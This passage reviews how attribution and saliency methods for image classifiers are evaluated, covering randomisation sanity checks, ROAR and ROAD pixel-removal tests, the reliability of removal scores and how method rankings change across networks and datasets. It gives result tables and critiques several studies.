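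Zhang and colleagues defend simple tests against the objection that success in a simple case predicts little. They argue that people present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a certain kind, so failure on one such network refutes that claim. Confirming it would require success on every network of that kind. On this view, a simple test can rule out methods or settings before anyone uses them on a network whose correct map is unknown.

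The logic is sound, but refuting a general claim matters to a user only if the cause of the failure is also present in the user's network. Feature leakage meets this condition fairly well, since it requires only that useful features appear in different places, as they do in most photographs. So does the problem with black reference images. A failure caused by a detector that accepts a single shade of orange would be much less worrying. A small experiment is therefore most useful when it identifies why a method fails, as the version of BlockMNIST with a fixed digit did, because researchers can then look for the same cause in a larger network.

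## Where the tests agree and disagree about the same methods

An attribution method can do well in one test and badly in another. The table compares seven methods across four kinds of test. The results in each column come from a single experiment and can be compared with each other, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from a different model or kind of data. The experiments are the randomisation checks that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues, ROAR on photographs by Hooker and colleagues, and the bird photographs with planted artefacts by Zhou and colleagues. A dash means the experiment didn't include the method.

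| Method | Randomisation checks | Removal without retraining | ROAR | Planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | 0.127 | Worse than random (slightly better if squared) | Unreliable |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | 0.255, with random reference images | Worse than random (slightly better if squared) | Found 82% of added words* |
| SmoothGrad | Changes with random labels | First of four versions of Integrated Gradients under ROAD* | Mostly no better than the gradient | Unreliable |
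| SmoothGrad-Squared | – | Third of the same four* | Much better than random | Poor on backgrounds, by a disputed reference* |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | 0.236 | – | Unreliable |
| LIME | – | Better than random on text* | Little better than random* | Unreliable |
| SHAP | – | First, or worse than random, depending on the order* | Little better than random* | Best of the five, but unreliable |

The tests come closest to agreeing about Guided Backprop, which isn't in the table. It failed the randomisation checks, and it did worse than a random ordering of pixels when Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of them. Rong and colleagues found that it performed badly under ROAD in both removal orders. It also did badly in Yang and Kim's comparison of object and scene networks.

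The tests disagree more often than they agree. Sometimes this is because they measure different things, sometimes because the removal procedure has effects of its own, and sometimes because the researchers used different networks.

### Gradients that pass the randomisation checks but fail ROAR

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues test this in two ways. In the parameter check, they replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare the map with the original after each step. This takes 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. They also randomise one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

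The label check compares a method's maps of test images for two networks. One network learned the correct labels. The other was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and it can only guess on new images. If shuffling the diagnoses of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps couldn't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both checks. In the parameter check, Guided Backprop maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps. An edge filter would fail both checks, since it uses neither the network nor the labels.

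A method that fails is therefore a poor tool for debugging a network. A method that passes produces maps that depend on the network, but those maps may still rank the wrong pixels first. For example, reversing the order of the scores in a gradient map produces a map that depends on the weights just as much as the original. The reversed map passes both checks, even though it ranks the most influential pixel last.

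Passing these checks therefore doesn't contradict the gradient's worse-than-random result under ROAR, which also depends on how signs are treated and on what the retrained network learns. The result of Hesse and colleagues' test, which uses nearly the same network, seems to fall in between, because the gradient's ranking of patches was only weakly informative.

Researchers still run the parameter check and sometimes infer too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it layer by layer to a new kind of image network, finds that the maps change a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which would also be true of maps that highlighted the least important regions.

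### Disputes over how to run the checks

Integrated Gradients had mixed results in the parameter check. After several blocks of the network were randomized, its maps still showed a bird's outline, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in an order similar to the original. But with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The method's formula explains much of this. With a black reference, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network. Suppose a white digit covers 20% of a black image, and the trained and random networks have unrelated gradients. Ranking the pixels by absolute score puts the black ones in a tie for last place in both maps, which is enough to give a rank correlation of about 0.98. Ranking them by signed score puts the black pixels in the middle and the white ones above or below them at random, so the same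 two maps have a correlation of about 0.

Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals, measured by structural similarity, as Guided Backprop's did. But Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and Guided Backprop as failing.

There can also be a good reason for a map to stay similar when the network's weights are randomised. The 2018 paper analyses a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a flat area but changes near an edge, so edges stand out in the gradient map even if the filter is random. The trained and random networks both respond to edges, so a correct map of either should show that.

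*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tries to control for such effects with images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to identify the shape and another the digit, so correct maps of the two should highlight different places. The gradient and Guided Backprop both passed this version of the check, and the paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer one to the other. Yang and Kim's result for Guided Backprop was much less favourable, but they pasted objects into natural scenes, where the method may be more likely to highlight the irrelevant object.

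*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised every weight of a small network trained on synthetic images, and all the methods it compared passed this check. The check therefore can't help anyone choose between those methods. It is most useful for rejecting a method early, before more demanding tests.

### One method in first and last place

The removal procedure can reverse a test's result even when the network, the images and the saliency maps stay the same. This happened to SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients in Rong and colleagues' experiments. The table shows that method's rank among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, with retraining in every test.

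| Fill for removed pixels | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 4th | 1st |
| Estimate from neighbouring pixels, plus noise | 1st | 1st |

When the tester fills the removed pixels with a fixed colour, changing only the removal order moves the method from last place to first. Changing only the fill has the same effect when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first.

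Class information leakage can explain both reversals. If the retrained network can predict the class from the mask, accuracy stays high whether the tester removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. High accuracy is a bad result in the first case and a good one in the second. With the fill that hides the mask, the method still came first in both orders, which suggests its maps were better than the usual ROAR score implied.

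However, a more convincing fill doesn't always make the two removal orders agree. When Rong and colleagues filled the gaps in Food-101 photographs with a generative network, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.44 without retraining, lower than with either of the simpler fills. The methods' results were close on this dataset, but unrealistic fills alone probably don't explain the disagreement.

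SmoothGrad-Squared, by contrast, did very well in Hooker and colleagues' experiment but ranked third of four under ROAD. ROAD hides the mask, which may have reduced the method's advantage. Song and colleagues found that both tests favour blurry masks, so a bias towards blur can't explain the change by itself. The two experiments also used different networks and photographs.

### How reliable removal scores are

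Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, evaluated removal scores using statistics from psychological testing. They checked whether the scores rank attribution methods consistently across images, much as one might check whether several examiners rank the same candidates consistently. If the rankings disagree completely from image to image, they are of little use.

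Tomsett and colleagues compared four saliency methods and an edge filter, included as a control, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the mean colour or random colours, and computed the AOPC for both removal orders. They also computed faithfulness, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

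They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking of methods, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The next table leaves out the edge filter and uses 100 replaced pixels for AOPC.

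| Score | Alpha with mean colour | Alpha with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge filter raised the highest value to 0.48, mainly because the filter's rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods. Even then, a method's average score poorly predicted its rank on the next image.

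This doesn't make the averages unreliable, because with 10,000 images their confidence intervals were very narrow. The rankings may also vary partly because different methods work best on different images, which alpha can't distinguish from noise in the score. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as proof only that removal scores *can* be unreliable.

The reversal between removal orders is harder to excuse. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, these two methods did worse than a random order, and the best results came from deep Taylor decomposition and an edge filter that doesn't use the network.

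Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. An edge filter gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these removes little information. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input assign negative as well as positive scores, so the tester removes strongly negative pixels before those with scores near zero. This seemed to matter most when the network was very confident. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 0.8, both methods did better than removing pixels in random order.

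Across single images, SHAP's AOPC values from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A good map should have a high value when the most relevant pixels go first and a low one when the least relevant go first, so the correlation should be negative if both scores measure the quality of the map. It is probably positive because some predictions change easily whichever pixels the tester removes, so the score partly measures how fragile the prediction is.

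Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2026) have since proposed *FRIES*, a framework for estimating how inconsistent such scores are. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores and looking for ways to trick each one, as the edge filter did.

### Rankings that change with the network and the data

Many comparisons of attribution methods use only one or two networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, drawn from six convolutional networks and four image datasets (satellite photographs, food, scenes and ImageNet). Each combination was tested with both removal orders, giving 26 settings, all without retraining.

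For three networks and three of the datasets, they computed rank correlations between settings that differed in only one respect, and called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order | 9 | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backprop did well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but came third from last on food images with the same type of network.

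The threshold is fairly strict for a ranking of only eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Some of the weaker correlations could therefore come from a few methods with similar scores swapping places. But Duan and colleagues also ranked the methods at several points while training a single network, and these rankings were nearly identical, so something about the network or the data must influence the scores systematically.

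The experiment can't identify the cause of the disagreement. A method may describe one network better than another, in which case the test results should differ. Alternatively, one network may react more strongly to damaged images. Duan and colleagues repeated four settings with ROAD's fill, which should reduce the second effect, and still found no strong correlations. Those four settings paired one network and dataset with another network and dataset, so they don't separate the network's influence from the dataset's.

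To rank the methods overall, Duan and colleagues count how often each method beats each other method across the 26 settings, convert these shares to log-odds, and find the scores that fit them best. The gradient multiplied by the input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. The plain gradient scored −0.05, and deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backprop, came last with −3.97. The gap between the top two scores implies that the first method beats the second in only about 56% of settings, so there is little reason to prefer it.

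Duan and colleagues expect the effects of damaged images to cancel out as the settings become more varied. That would work for errors that differ between settings, but not for a bias they all share. The top three methods base their scores on a pixel's difference from a reference value, so a pixel that already has that value scores zero. If a tester also uses that value to fill in removed pixels, removing such a pixel has no effect, and these methods get part of the ranking right automatically. Their success may not carry over to a different fill.

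### What recent reviews say about evaluation practice

Sarpong and Commey, who drew on 105 works for their 2026 survey of attribution methods, note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable. When two methods give different maps of the same prediction, Sarpong and Commey think the question of which map is correct usually has no single answer, because it depends on which requirements the reader prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist to help researchers state the assumptions behind their maps, such as the reference input and the distribution of replacement values.

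Such reporting would make it easier to tell whether two studies disagree about a method or merely tested it differently. But the question is more answerable than Sarpong and Commey suggest. Once someone specifies the change and the output, the effect on the network can be measured, and one map can predict it better than another. For example, we can measure how much the score for "flatworm" falls when grey covers a certain patch.

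Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed research on training networks to produce better maps in 2026 and found that most studies mainly check whether the maps overlap with regions that people have marked. A smaller group also tests faithfulness, for instance with occlusion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, or deletion and insertion. In their own experiments, neither closer agreement with the marked regions nor better accuracy without the shortcut reliably came with better removal scores. Studies that each report only one of these measures can therefore reach different conclusions about the same network.
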